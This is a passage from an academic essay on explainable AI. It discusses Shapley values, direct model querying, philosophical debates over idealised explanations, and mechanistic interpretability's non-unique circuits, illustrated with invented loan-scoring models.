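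*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) tested a similar idea on house prices by calculating Shapley values against one comparison house at a time. These values had the expected sign, such as a positive effect for a larger floor area, more often than other versions did. This test measures agreement with common sense about houses, which the model's predictions may not follow.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the most general account of what added knowledge can do. They start with the models the user considers possible, keep those that give the known output for the case, and then keep only those that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of cases.

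By this standard, a user learns nothing from the gradient if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function can bend right next to the case. Knowing a limit on the function's steepness doesn't help. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on how quickly the slope changes. For example, suppose a score rises by 2 points per thousand at an income of 30 thousand, and that slope can't change by more than 0.1 per thousand. A raise of 5 thousand must then add between 8.75 and 11.25 points.

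This result is less favourable to the gradient than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, who prove that the gradient always reveals whether a feature matters if the change is small enough. In their proof, how small the change must be can depend on the model. A user who doesn't know the model can't tell whether the change she has in mind is small enough, so the less favourable result is the relevant one for her.

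Günther and colleagues study SHAP on decision trees, which reach a score through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the tree can be any depth, a SHAP explanation is uninformative, and adding any finite number of further SHAP explanations doesn't help. This is because a deep tree can isolate each case in a sample so narrowly that the tree's output there doesn't affect the SHAP values in the explanation. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

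They also consider data that lie on a straight line, like the records in the flat-tax country. For one class of step-shaped models, interventional SHAP values then give no information about the scores of real applicants other than the one explained. Changing the model's outputs only for combinations that never occur can produce any SHAP values the model could otherwise have, without changing any real applicant's score. This limitation comes from the same property that lets SHAP distinguish models A and B.

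As Günther and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation can count as "informative" while revealing very little. A tree limited to 20 questions in a row can still have more than a million different scores, and an explanation that rules out one pattern among them would qualify. Their negative results also cover only whether an explanation excludes something with certainty. An explanation that excludes nothing might still make some models much less likely than others, a possibility they leave to future work. Still, they seem right to advise that lenders who want people to draw conclusions from an explanation also tell them how simple the model is.

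In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) also give a positive result on the more basic question of whether a model uses a feature at all. They first show that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real case and still affect the model's outputs for those cases. In their example, the data form a ring, and they choose the outputs off the ring so that the feature's contributions cancel out.

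They prove that this can't happen if a feature's SHAP values are zero for every recombination of the feature values in the data, such as one person's income with another's tax. The model's output for those combinations then doesn't depend on the feature. An analyst can get a sample of such combinations by shuffling each column separately before running SHAP.

The guarantee is much weaker when the values are merely small. If a model has *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the feature's average absolute SHAP value on the recombined data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below

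*d*²ε.

With ten features and an average of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can find out how it responds to a change by making the change and looking at the output. In the three-rule example, a single query at (1, 0) returns 0, 1 or ½, which identifies the rule. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the question and querying the model until that question is answered.

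They prove that this works for the spurious-feature task if the output can't change by more than *L* for each unit of change in the feature. Suppose that some value within a distance δ changes the output by at least ε. Because the output can't jump, it must also differ at nearby values, and random queries will eventually hit one of them. The test makes *n* random queries and reports an effect if any output differs. It never reports an effect that isn't there, and they give its chance of finding a real one as

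1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

The 2 assumes there is room on both sides of the value with the largest effect. If that value is at the edge of the range, the 2 should be a 1. Suppose a score can change by at most 6 points per thousand of income, and the applicant asks whether any raise of up to 10 thousand would change her score by at least 10 points. Even with the 1, 20 random queries would find such an effect at least 97% of the time. The same limit on steepness does not help SHAP, because Bilodeau's theorem still holds under it.

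The number of queries needed rises quickly when several features change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would usually be enough to find out whether a 5% change in the pixels can change the output by 1%. If the effect is in a corner of the range, the edge correction applies to all ten pixels, and the number rises to more than 20 million. They also prove that no method of querying can avoid this growth without knowing more about the model.

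To explain a refusal, a lender can often vary one feature at a time. It could run the refused applicant's record through the model with every whole-number income from 0 to 100, keeping her tax at 12. Model A would approve her at incomes of 40 and above. Model D would approve her at 20 and below, and at 47 and above. Model B would not approve her at any income, although it would at 40 if her tax rose with her income. A lender that bases its letter on such queries therefore has to state what else it changed.

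Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, apply direct querying to three public loan datasets. For each refused applicant and each feature, they list the changes that are possible (age, for example, can't change at will) and calculate the share that would lead to approval. They call a feature responsive if at least one change would. They then check whether the top four features from SHAP and LIME include a responsive one. These are the results for logistic regression, as shares of all refused applicants:

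| Dataset | A single change would lead to approval | SHAP cites a responsive feature | LIME cites a responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41% | 23% | 7% |
| German loan applicants | 74% | 0% | 8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72% | 53% | 35% |

Even a perfect list of features could not help refused applicants for whom changing one feature was not enough. Some of them would have to change several features at once, and 22% of those refused in the FICO data could not get approved by any change. Among applicants whom a single change would help, SHAP cited a suitable feature for just over half in the FICO data and for none in the German data.

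Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, so these failures don't come from the kind of nonlinearity in model D. SHAP ranks features by how far they moved the score from the average, regardless of whether the applicant can change them or whether the change would be enough. Excluding features that nobody can change raised SHAP's figure for the German data from 0% to 35%. These results are evidence against using the list as advice, but they aren't evidence that it states the reasons inaccurately.

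Some of the models did behave like model D. Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on the Give Me Some Credit data and tested 500 possible changes to each feature an applicant could change. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had cut this to 66%, but not if she had cut it to 55%. Another earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Monthly income appeared in 48% of the SHAP explanations for this model, and an applicant who saw it on her list would naturally try to earn more.

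## Whether a simplified account of a model can be a true explanation

An applicant who sees monthly income on her list of features and decides to earn more may be drawing a conclusion the list doesn't support. Some critics blame the explanation rather than the reader, because they regard post-hoc explanations as rationalisations, like the respectable reason a person gives for a choice made on other grounds. In 2021, Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine, called such explanations "fool's gold" that produces only "ersatz understanding" of a model.

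### The rationalisation objection

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states what he considers the best version of the objection:

1. A post-hoc explanation consists of a second model, which does not compute the same function as the original.
2. The second model's outputs sometimes differ from the original's.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding of the original.
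4. So post-hoc explanations give no significant understanding of the models they explain.

As worded, the first two premises are nearly equivalent, because two models with different functions must disagree on some input. But Fleisher also describes the objection in terms of different algorithms, which makes the first premise a claim about steps. On that reading, one premise can be true while the other is false. If someone used model A as a surrogate for model C, its outputs would always match C's, even though it skips a step. A reader who wanted to know C's rule could still learn it from A.

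Both premises apply to LIME. Its surrogate for the product model adds where the model multiplies. The surrogate gives 11 at (4, 3), where the model gives 12, and −6 at (0, 0), where the model gives 0.

The critics' objections don't apply to the gradient or exact Shapley values. The gradient of (2, 3) is the slope of the product model, and the Shapley values of 3 and 3 are averages of differences between that model's outputs. Neither method builds a second model that could differ from the original. Software that estimates Shapley values by sampling can get them slightly wrong, but that is measurement error. These methods can still mislead, as when income gets −40 under both model A and model D, but the critics would need a different argument to show it.

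### Idealised models in science

Fleisher accepts the first two premises for methods like LIME and rejects the third. He argues that people learn from many scientific models even though these also work differently from the things they describe and make imperfect predictions. On his account, someone understands why a thing happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and can use that information. Understanding comes in degrees, so a student of Newton's mechanics understands something about why objects fall, although general relativity is more accurate.

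A deliberate misrepresentation in a scientific model is called an idealisation. The standard example is the ideal gas law,

*PV* = *nRT*,

which relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to the amount of gas *n* and its temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. The law treats molecules as if they never interacted. They do, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for this, is accurate over a wider range of conditions. The simpler law is still close enough for many purposes, and physicists know when it fails.

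Fleisher's other example is a model that departs further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for others that have not. Biologists explain how this habit could have evolved by modelling it as a game in which pairs of players do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect their evolution, but leaving them out makes it easier to see the long-term benefit of sharing.

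Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in these examples and argues that LIME has all of them. Idealisations simplify, as LIME does when it replaces an unmanageable function with a weighted sum. They flag what makes no important difference, as LIME does when it greys out parts of a photograph. They also focus attention on one pattern among many, as LIME does when it uses only cases close to the one it explains. It can therefore leave out a feature that would matter only if it changed drastically. Fleisher thinks this suits loan applicants, who can do more with knowing the effect of a small change in income than the effect of an enormous change in their existing loans.

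This is a good reply to the third premise, which would also rule out the gas law as an explanation. It doesn't show that any particular explanation is a successful idealisation, and Fleisher doesn't claim that it does. He concedes that explanation methods often give conflicting results, that some are easy to manipulate, and that good uses may be rare at present. He concludes only that the critics have no sound objection in principle.

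He is less convincing on how anyone could tell a good idealisation from a just-so story. He replies that scientists have the same difficulty because they know bat evolution only through models, which they judge by their predictions and other virtues. But a lender has less excuse for relying on an untested surrogate, because it can run its own model on any invented application, unlike scientists, who can't rerun the evolution of bats.

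### What an idealisation may leave out

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. Her example of a failure is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption.

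The gas law is false too, so falsehood alone doesn't stop a simplified account from explaining. Sullivan adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's condition that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Physicists can check this for the gas law by adding terms for the interactions between molecules, which contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature.

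The bat model would fail this condition, because population size and sexual reproduction do make a difference. Fleisher's third benefit allows simplifications that Sullivan's condition rules out. The right standard depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to understand the effect of sharing can leave out other real influences, but a lender that has to name the main factors in a refusal cannot.

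One of Sullivan's proposed tests is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model makes the same decision. She knew of no experiment that had used this test, but it is easy to apply to the refused applicant. Suppose the applicant's letter cites only income, and we remove her tax by replacing her figure of 12 with the population average of 20. Model A still gives her 60 and refuses her, so the letter passes. Model B now gives her 100 and accepts her, so the letter fails, having omitted the only feature that affected that model's decision.

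The result depends on how the tester removes a feature. If the tester replaces her tax with the usual tax for someone with her income, the value is 12 again, and the letter passes for both models. The same choice distinguishes interventional from conditional Shapley values.

An explanation that passes the test can still lead the applicant to the wrong conclusion. If a missed payment and a card over its limit are each enough for a refusal, and she has both, a letter that cites only one passes, because the lender would refuse her for that one alone. "Low income" would also pass for model D, even though a raise to 40 would lower her score. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may also have to reproduce the model's outputs, which would rule out a surrogate that predicted a higher score from D at 40.

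### What the applicant would have to know

The users of an idealisation also need to know where it departs from the truth. Sullivan attributes much of the gas law's success to the fact that its users generally know enough physics to recognise its false assumptions. Flagging relies on the same kind of knowledge, since it works by stating something so obviously untrue that no competent user would take it literally. For example, a biologist who reads about an infinite population of bats knows that no such population exists.

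An applicant who reads "low income" in a refusal letter has no reason to take it as an idealisation rather than a statement of fact. If the lender used LIME, she won't know which made-up cases the software considered or how badly the surrogate fitted them. Tekkesinoglu's *When Explanations Deceive* (2026) points out that explanations can conceal critical limitations even when nobody intends to deceive. Sending the applicant the technical details might only give her an explanation she can't use. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which designed explanations for software that detects fake reviews, warns against accounts that are true to the model but unusable, and also against friendly stories with little connection to what the model did.

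The lender could more simply make a small claim that is exactly true. If it runs model A, it can tell her that an income of 40 would have been enough with everything else on her application unchanged. This leaves out almost everything about the model without misdescribing any of it. Philosophers often call this abstraction, as opposed to idealisation. A short explanation can therefore be literally true, in which case it doesn't need Fleisher's defence.

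Fleisher himself says that if a lender tells an applicant her income was too low, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision". Otherwise the lender has failed to respect her right to an explanation. His defence of idealisation therefore covers a LIME surrogate that treats a curved function as straight, but not a false reason that the lender draws from it, such as low income when the lender runs model B.

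### Explanations as maps

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defends approximate models on different grounds. He argues that a wholly true causal explanation of a complex network's decision is impossible to get, so researchers should aim for understanding, which doesn't require every statement to be true. He compares approximate models to a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels but has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. An approximate model can likewise be "true enough" for a purpose if it is as faithful as possible to the original model and "absolutely transparent" about its limitations.

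The main difficulty is that some errors matter much more than others. Páez discusses the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man plainly doesn't understand the fire. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, yet it would be odd to deny that the engineer could understand the collapse.

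But Newton's physics is very nearly right about bridges and can lead an engineer to the real cause. The man with the burned house has the wrong cause, and so does an applicant who reads that income counted against her under model B. A passenger whose map shows a station on the wrong line is similarly misled.

Páez also criticises LIME and similar methods when they only relate inputs to outputs. He compares relying on them to trusting an oracle, and argues that changing inputs and watching the results isn't genuine counterfactual reasoning, which requires knowledge of how the model works. That seems too strict for a single case, since running model A with an income of 40 shows what it would do with that income. He is right that a few such trials are a weak basis for generalising, as model D's changes of direction show.

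### Three questions about one refusal

"Why was she refused?" can be a question about the lender's model, about borrowers in general or about the lender's conduct:

| Question | What the answer has to be true of | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give her 60? | The model | It doubles income, and hers is 30 |
| Why do people with low incomes default more often? | Borrowers | They have no savings to fall back on when a bill arrives |
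| Was it right to refuse her? | Her circumstances and the standards that lenders should meet | The records were correct, and the risk was too high under a lawful policy |

An explanation can correctly state why a model produced a score even when the decision based on that score is unjustified. If model B refuses an applicant because a clerk mistyped her tax, a letter that cites tax explains the score correctly, but the refusal is unjustified.

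An explanation can also justify a decision without giving the real reason for it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but whose real reason is a fear that the change would affect the manager's own role. If money really is short, the stated reason is a good justification. But it is no guide to action, because the manager would still reject the proposal if the money were available.

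### Reasons good enough to judge a decision

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* addresses the third question. He argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified from a brief explanation that lets them predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. The explanation need not describe the system's calculations. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know that it hoped to protect the area's recreational facilities, and scans of the councillors' brains would not help them. Zerilli thinks a machine doing a person's job should normally have to meet the same standard.

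One of Zerilli's examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background. Snow is not a property of wolves, so anyone who knows about wolves can reject this reason without understanding the classifier's arithmetic. Zerilli accepts that an explanation helps people assess a decision only if they already know the standards of the field.

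Zerilli agrees that the cited factors must have been "in fact operative", but he relies on successful prediction to verify this, and that is the weak point in his argument. Income predicts every decision that model B makes about real applicants, yet it is never operative. As evidence, Zerilli cites a finding that two variables, age and number of previous convictions, were enough to predict the scores of a criminal risk tool that used 137. The finding shows that the tool is easy to predict, but not that those two variables produced the scores.

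Zerilli imagines a model that uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race, and an explanation that cites race, which the model never received. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It might be valuable to someone investigating discrimination, but it would be useless to a defendant whose criminal record contained a mistake, because it wouldn't show that the model had used the record.

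Testing predictions on cases where the candidate features come apart, like the invented applicants who separate models A and B, would repair his standard.

The fact that people often give reasons that weren't really theirs doesn't justify a lower standard for explanations of models. A lender can rerun its model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision. Philosophers disagree about whether explanations of opaque systems can provide public reasons that justify the systems' outputs. Koskinen has argued that they cannot, while Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that they can and adds that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people.

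### The defence in medicine

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that such explanations can help doctors predict a system's behaviour, make more accurate diagnoses and justify their decisions to patients. They cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw highlighted regions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who used the black-box system alone. Experts given explanations were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

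They also report contrary evidence from other experiments, in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones, and some explanations made people more inclined to defer to the machine. Hatherley and colleagues think better design can reduce these risks, for example by making doctors record their own judgement before they see the system's.

The radiology result is a good reason to show doctors the highlighted regions, but it is weaker evidence that the model used those regions. A highlight could help simply by directing the radiologist's attention to a lesion, and an outline drawn by a different program might work just as well. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's highlights with equally plausible ones from another source.

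The benefit also varies with the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people worked with an AI system. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews, but when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations offered little they could not work out themselves.

This defence is hard to extend to refusal letters. A radiologist has the X-ray and can decide that the system is wrong, but a refused applicant does not decide whether to trust the model's output and can usually check the reason only against her own records. A false reason that improved a doctor's diagnoses might be worth keeping, but one in a refusal letter would lead the applicant to check the wrong entry in her records.

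### From the model to the world

Even a true explanation of a model may be a poor guide to the world the model describes. Zerilli describes a system that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who concluded from this that asthma protects people could do serious harm.

Oh and Jin generalize this argument. Tests of reliability compare a model's predictions with what happens, and tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model. Neither is a test of how the phenomenon itself works. Even when the model and the explanation pass, a scientist still lacks a justification for claims about the phenomenon's causes or mechanisms, and stricter tests of either kind don't provide one.

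Networks trained to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label left and right. Researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. This explanation correctly identified an input the networks used, but it did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

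Their most extreme case is a model that matches the phenomenon on every possible input. A second model could also match it by different steps, as C does with A. If one of the models happens to follow the same steps as the phenomenon, a faithful explanation of its computation will also be true of the world. But a scientist who believed the explanation was true of the world only because the model was reliable and the explanation faithful would be right by luck, since the other model would have passed the same tests.

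This argument is convincing about steps but less so about inputs and rules. If a model really matched the phenomenon on every input, including those produced by intervening in the world, it would depend on the same inputs by the same rule. It would also get the counterfactual relations between input and output right, and Oh and Jin count such relations as part of a phenomenon's structure. But nobody has tested a model that thoroughly. A lender's records could show that model A predicts default perfectly without showing that low income causes default. Insecure jobs might cause both, and then a grant that raised people's incomes might not change their default rate.

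Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more hopeful about using explanations in science, if researchers turn them into testable claims. They also show that researchers can find out what a model has learned without finding out how it works. For example, when particle physicists removed certain physical information from a network's data, its performance collapsed. This showed that the network had been using that information, but not what steps it took internally.

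Oh's earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), defends post-hoc methods as a source of scientific knowledge. It describes a study of pancreatic tissue in which explanations of a model's predictions drew attention to fat cells near the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the clusters were closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. Oh presents this as knowledge gained through explanation. On Oh and Jin's later account, the explanation supplied a hypothesis, which the measurements then supported. The later account describes the study better, and it also leaves open whether the fat cells contribute to the disease, which the researchers suggested but the measurements could not establish.

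## Whether inspecting a model's internals identifies its process

Models A and C give the same output for every input, but an engineer who can open the software can tell them apart in one step, because model C calculates an intermediate value and model A does not. For the refused applicant's income of 30, model C calculates 12 and then multiplies it by 5 to get a score of 60. If the engineer overwrites the 12 with 16 before that multiplication, the score rises to 80 and the applicant gets her loan, although her application has not changed.

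Researchers call such a change an intervention. The new value can be zero, an average, or a value copied from another run of the same model. Copying a value this way is called patching. Model C calculates 16 for someone who earns 40, so the engineer has in effect patched part of that person's run into the applicant's.

Interventions are more informative than just reading a model's internal values. A common way to read them is with a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from what is stored inside a larger one. A probe could recover every real applicant's tax bill from model C's intermediate value, or from model A's income entry by multiplying it by 0.4, yet neither model uses tax. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a probe can show that information is present even when the model doesn't use it.

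### From units to an algorithm

Model C has only two steps, but a neural network can have billions of unlabelled internal units. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these units which algorithm a trained network follows. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it more narrowly, requiring its explanations to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes through its mechanism, and be open to refutation.

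Researchers use two main methods to identify a model's process from its internals. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour being studied, and then work out what its components do. To test a circuit, researchers switch off or overwrite everything outside it and check whether the outputs stay the same. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that act like its variables.

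The test for the second route is causal alignment. Suppose the candidate algorithm is "estimate the tax bill, then give five points per thousand", and the proposal is that model C stores the estimate in its intermediate value. Then for every income *i*, and every number *m* that an engineer might write there,

score(*i*, with the intermediate value set to *m*) = 5*m*.

Model C passes the test. If writing 16 had left the score at 60, the proposal would have been wrong, even if the stored value closely matched people's tax bills.

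### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can pass tests like these. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

Neither approach identified a single explanation. With the first, different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, different algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it.

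An invented network shows how this happens. It refuses an applicant who has missed a payment, has a card over its limit, or both, with 1 for each problem she has and 0 otherwise. The first internal unit adds the two inputs, the second copies the missed-payment input, and the third copies the card input. The network adds up the three units and refuses if the total is at least 1. There are eight ways to keep some units and set the rest to zero:

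| Units kept | Correct decisions for the four possible applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Second only | 3 |
| Third only | 3 |
| First only | 4 |
| Second and third | 4 |
| First and second | 4 |
| First and third | 4 |
| All three | 4 |

Five of the eight combinations of units pass. Two of these have no unit in common. One is the first unit alone, which counts problems, and the other is the second and third units together, which check for each problem separately. An engineer who switched off one unit at a time would find that no single unit is necessary.

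A stricter test would compare the totals as well as the decisions. Only the whole network passes that test, so the explanation is unique again, but it is no longer simpler than the network, and simplicity was the reason to look for a circuit.

The circuit made of the second and third units also has two readings. One is that the network refuses when either unit is 1, meaning "problem", and the other is that it accepts when both are 0, meaning "in order". Both describe the same procedure, so it hardly matters which a report uses. The choice between counting problems and checking them separately matters more, because it concerns which calculation the network performs.

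Causal alignment has a similar weakness, even for models A and C. Model A calculates only one value, 60. An analyst could describe it as the applicant's tax bill in units of 200, since 60 × 200 is 12,000. Overwriting the 60 with 80 is then the same as setting the tax estimate to 16,000, and the applicant passes, as the algorithm predicts. So the algorithm that seemed to fit only model C also fits model A, if the analyst may rescale a value before calling it "tax".

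Researchers can't simply rule out rescaling. They have to allow some translation between a network's numbers and an algorithm's variables, because networks don't store concepts in convenient units. Most allow only linear translations, such as multiplying by a constant, but even these make A and C hard to tell apart. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on the translation. The paper finds no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be once nonlinear ones are allowed. A claim that a network "implements" an algorithm therefore means little unless the analyst also states the translation used.

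### Circuits in language models

Toy networks might exaggerate the problem, since no one has to guess how a three-unit network works. Two later papers looked for the same problem in trained language models.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps to answer. One example goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons (single internal units) and overwrote their values with those from a run on the first step alone, where the right answer is Simba. In three small models, this made the model favour the intermediate answer over the correct one for 28 of 32 questions, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

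Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of the correct answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it was confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cut-off between the two groups after seeing some of the results. An answer the model is less sure of is presumably easier to change in more than one way. These subsets show which neurons can change the model's answer, but they don't show what normally produces the correct one.

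Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can mislead. A model chose between two options in questions about capital cities, and setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. By the usual standards, the selected neurons seemed to be part of how the model retrieves capitals. But their values were nearly the same for every capital question, so replacing them with values from other capital questions changed nothing.

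Similarly, a lender's model could add a fixed 20 points to every score. Removing them would get many applicants refused, even though they carry no information about any applicant. Setting the value to zero would not reveal this, but replacing it with the value from another applicant's run would, because the score would stay the same.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would report the same circuit. The question has legal importance in Europe, where the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, performs the much-studied task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". A program varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to switch off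 components and how to measure success, using only options from published implementations. It then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and how many components it depended on.

Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. In 73.2% of pairs of these circuits, the two circuits led to different statements about the behaviour. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next, from 28%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4% of their connections.

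The headline figure partly reflects circuit size, which analysts can set as they like. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the search does better than chance, though by less than one might hope. The study covers one small model and one task, and some of its combinations may be ones that no expert would choose. A statement about layers also gives the location of a calculation but very little information about what the calculation is. Even so, a provider that filed a single circuit as its system's "general logic" would risk having another analyst contradict it using equally defensible settings.

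### What non-uniqueness does and doesn't imply

There is a fact about how a network computes its output, and the developer has a complete record of it, because the software carries out every multiplication and addition in a known order. Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a successful case of "exact causal discovery" on a model's computation graph, the full map of its operations. But Karimi adds that nobody can follow billions of operations, so researchers have to group them into fewer, more meaningful parts. The non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found is in these shortened accounts. In the three-unit network, the full account is that all three units contribute to the total, and each smaller circuit is an incomplete description of a network with a built-in backup.

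Some explanations can still be ruled out. A circuit consisting only of the second unit fails, for example, because it gets one of the four applicants wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it fits the model, is well defined. Even if it is, several explanations could fit equally well.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic alternative of accepting an explanation that lets people predict and manipulate the network, even if it isn't unique. They suggest that if understanding does require uniqueness, the field may need stricter criteria. The pragmatic standard is sensible but more demanding than it sounds, because researchers have to test an explanation inside the complete network, with the backups still running. Although the circuit predicts every decision, someone who believed that the first unit was the whole explanation might switch it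 off to stop the network refusing people, and the refusals would continue because the other two units still work.

Non-uniqueness matters most when the question is whether a particular step takes place. Suppose that, under the ban on inferring ethnicity, a single network scores postcodes by both routes at once, directly and through an estimate of ethnicity, and that each route alone reproduces every decision. An auditor who found the direct route first could honestly report a circuit with no estimate of ethnicity in it, and the report would pass the usual test even though the network was still inferring ethnicity illegally. To establish that a step is absent, the auditor has to search the whole network for it.

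### Comparing two networks without interpreting either

It might be possible to find out whether two networks share an algorithm even if nobody can settle on the right description of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to do this without first saying what the algorithm is. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

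The method has three steps:

1. For each network, find components that play no part in the behaviour, and alter them. The result is a variant that should still follow the same algorithm.
2. Compare the internal activity of the first network with that of its own variant and with that of the second network. Activity counts as similar if a linear formula can convert one set of values into the other. Then do the same starting from the second network.
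3. Repeat with many variants, and count how often a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

The method gives a score near 1 if the two networks share an algorithm, because a network's own variant should then be closer only about half the time. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

The first test used a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and check the result and two that count to detect duplicates. They built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. This is good evidence that internal activity can distinguish networks whose answers are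 nearly the same. The scores also reflect that two ways of sorting are more alike than sorting and counting.

The second test used the John-and-Mary task on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which earlier researchers had found to use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why a few cross-family pairs scored higher than expected. The standard for judging the scores is also less secure than in the first test, because it comes from circuit studies, and Mahale found that circuits for this task depend heavily on the analyst's settings.

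The third test compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The average score was 0.48. It was higher for full stops and closing brackets, where grammar matters more than meaning, but not for prepositions. This pattern fits expectations, though nobody knows the right answer.

Sun and Toneva also prove that the similarity of two networks' internal activity limits how different their interpretations can be, and that the similarity of their interpretations limits how different their internal activity can be. These limits are loose when an interpretation is so general that very different networks fit it. The method could save researchers a good deal of work by letting them interpret a small network and apply the result to a large one that matches it. They would still have to find out which components don't matter, which is part of a circuit analysis.

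The method would not distinguish model A from model C. Every value in either model is the applicant's income times a constant, so a linear formula converts one model's values exactly into the other's. That may be the right result for most purposes, but it means two models can count as running the "same algorithm" even when their individual steps differ. Any useful notion of an algorithm probably has to allow this.

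### Models built to be readable

A lender could avoid all of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using such models in high-stakes decisions. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) summarises her argument and applies it to bail, loans and hiring. The argument is that post-hoc explanations are inherently limited, whereas a model whose structure is already meaningful to people serves as its own explanation, with no approximation, and that in many cases such a model performs just as well as a black box.

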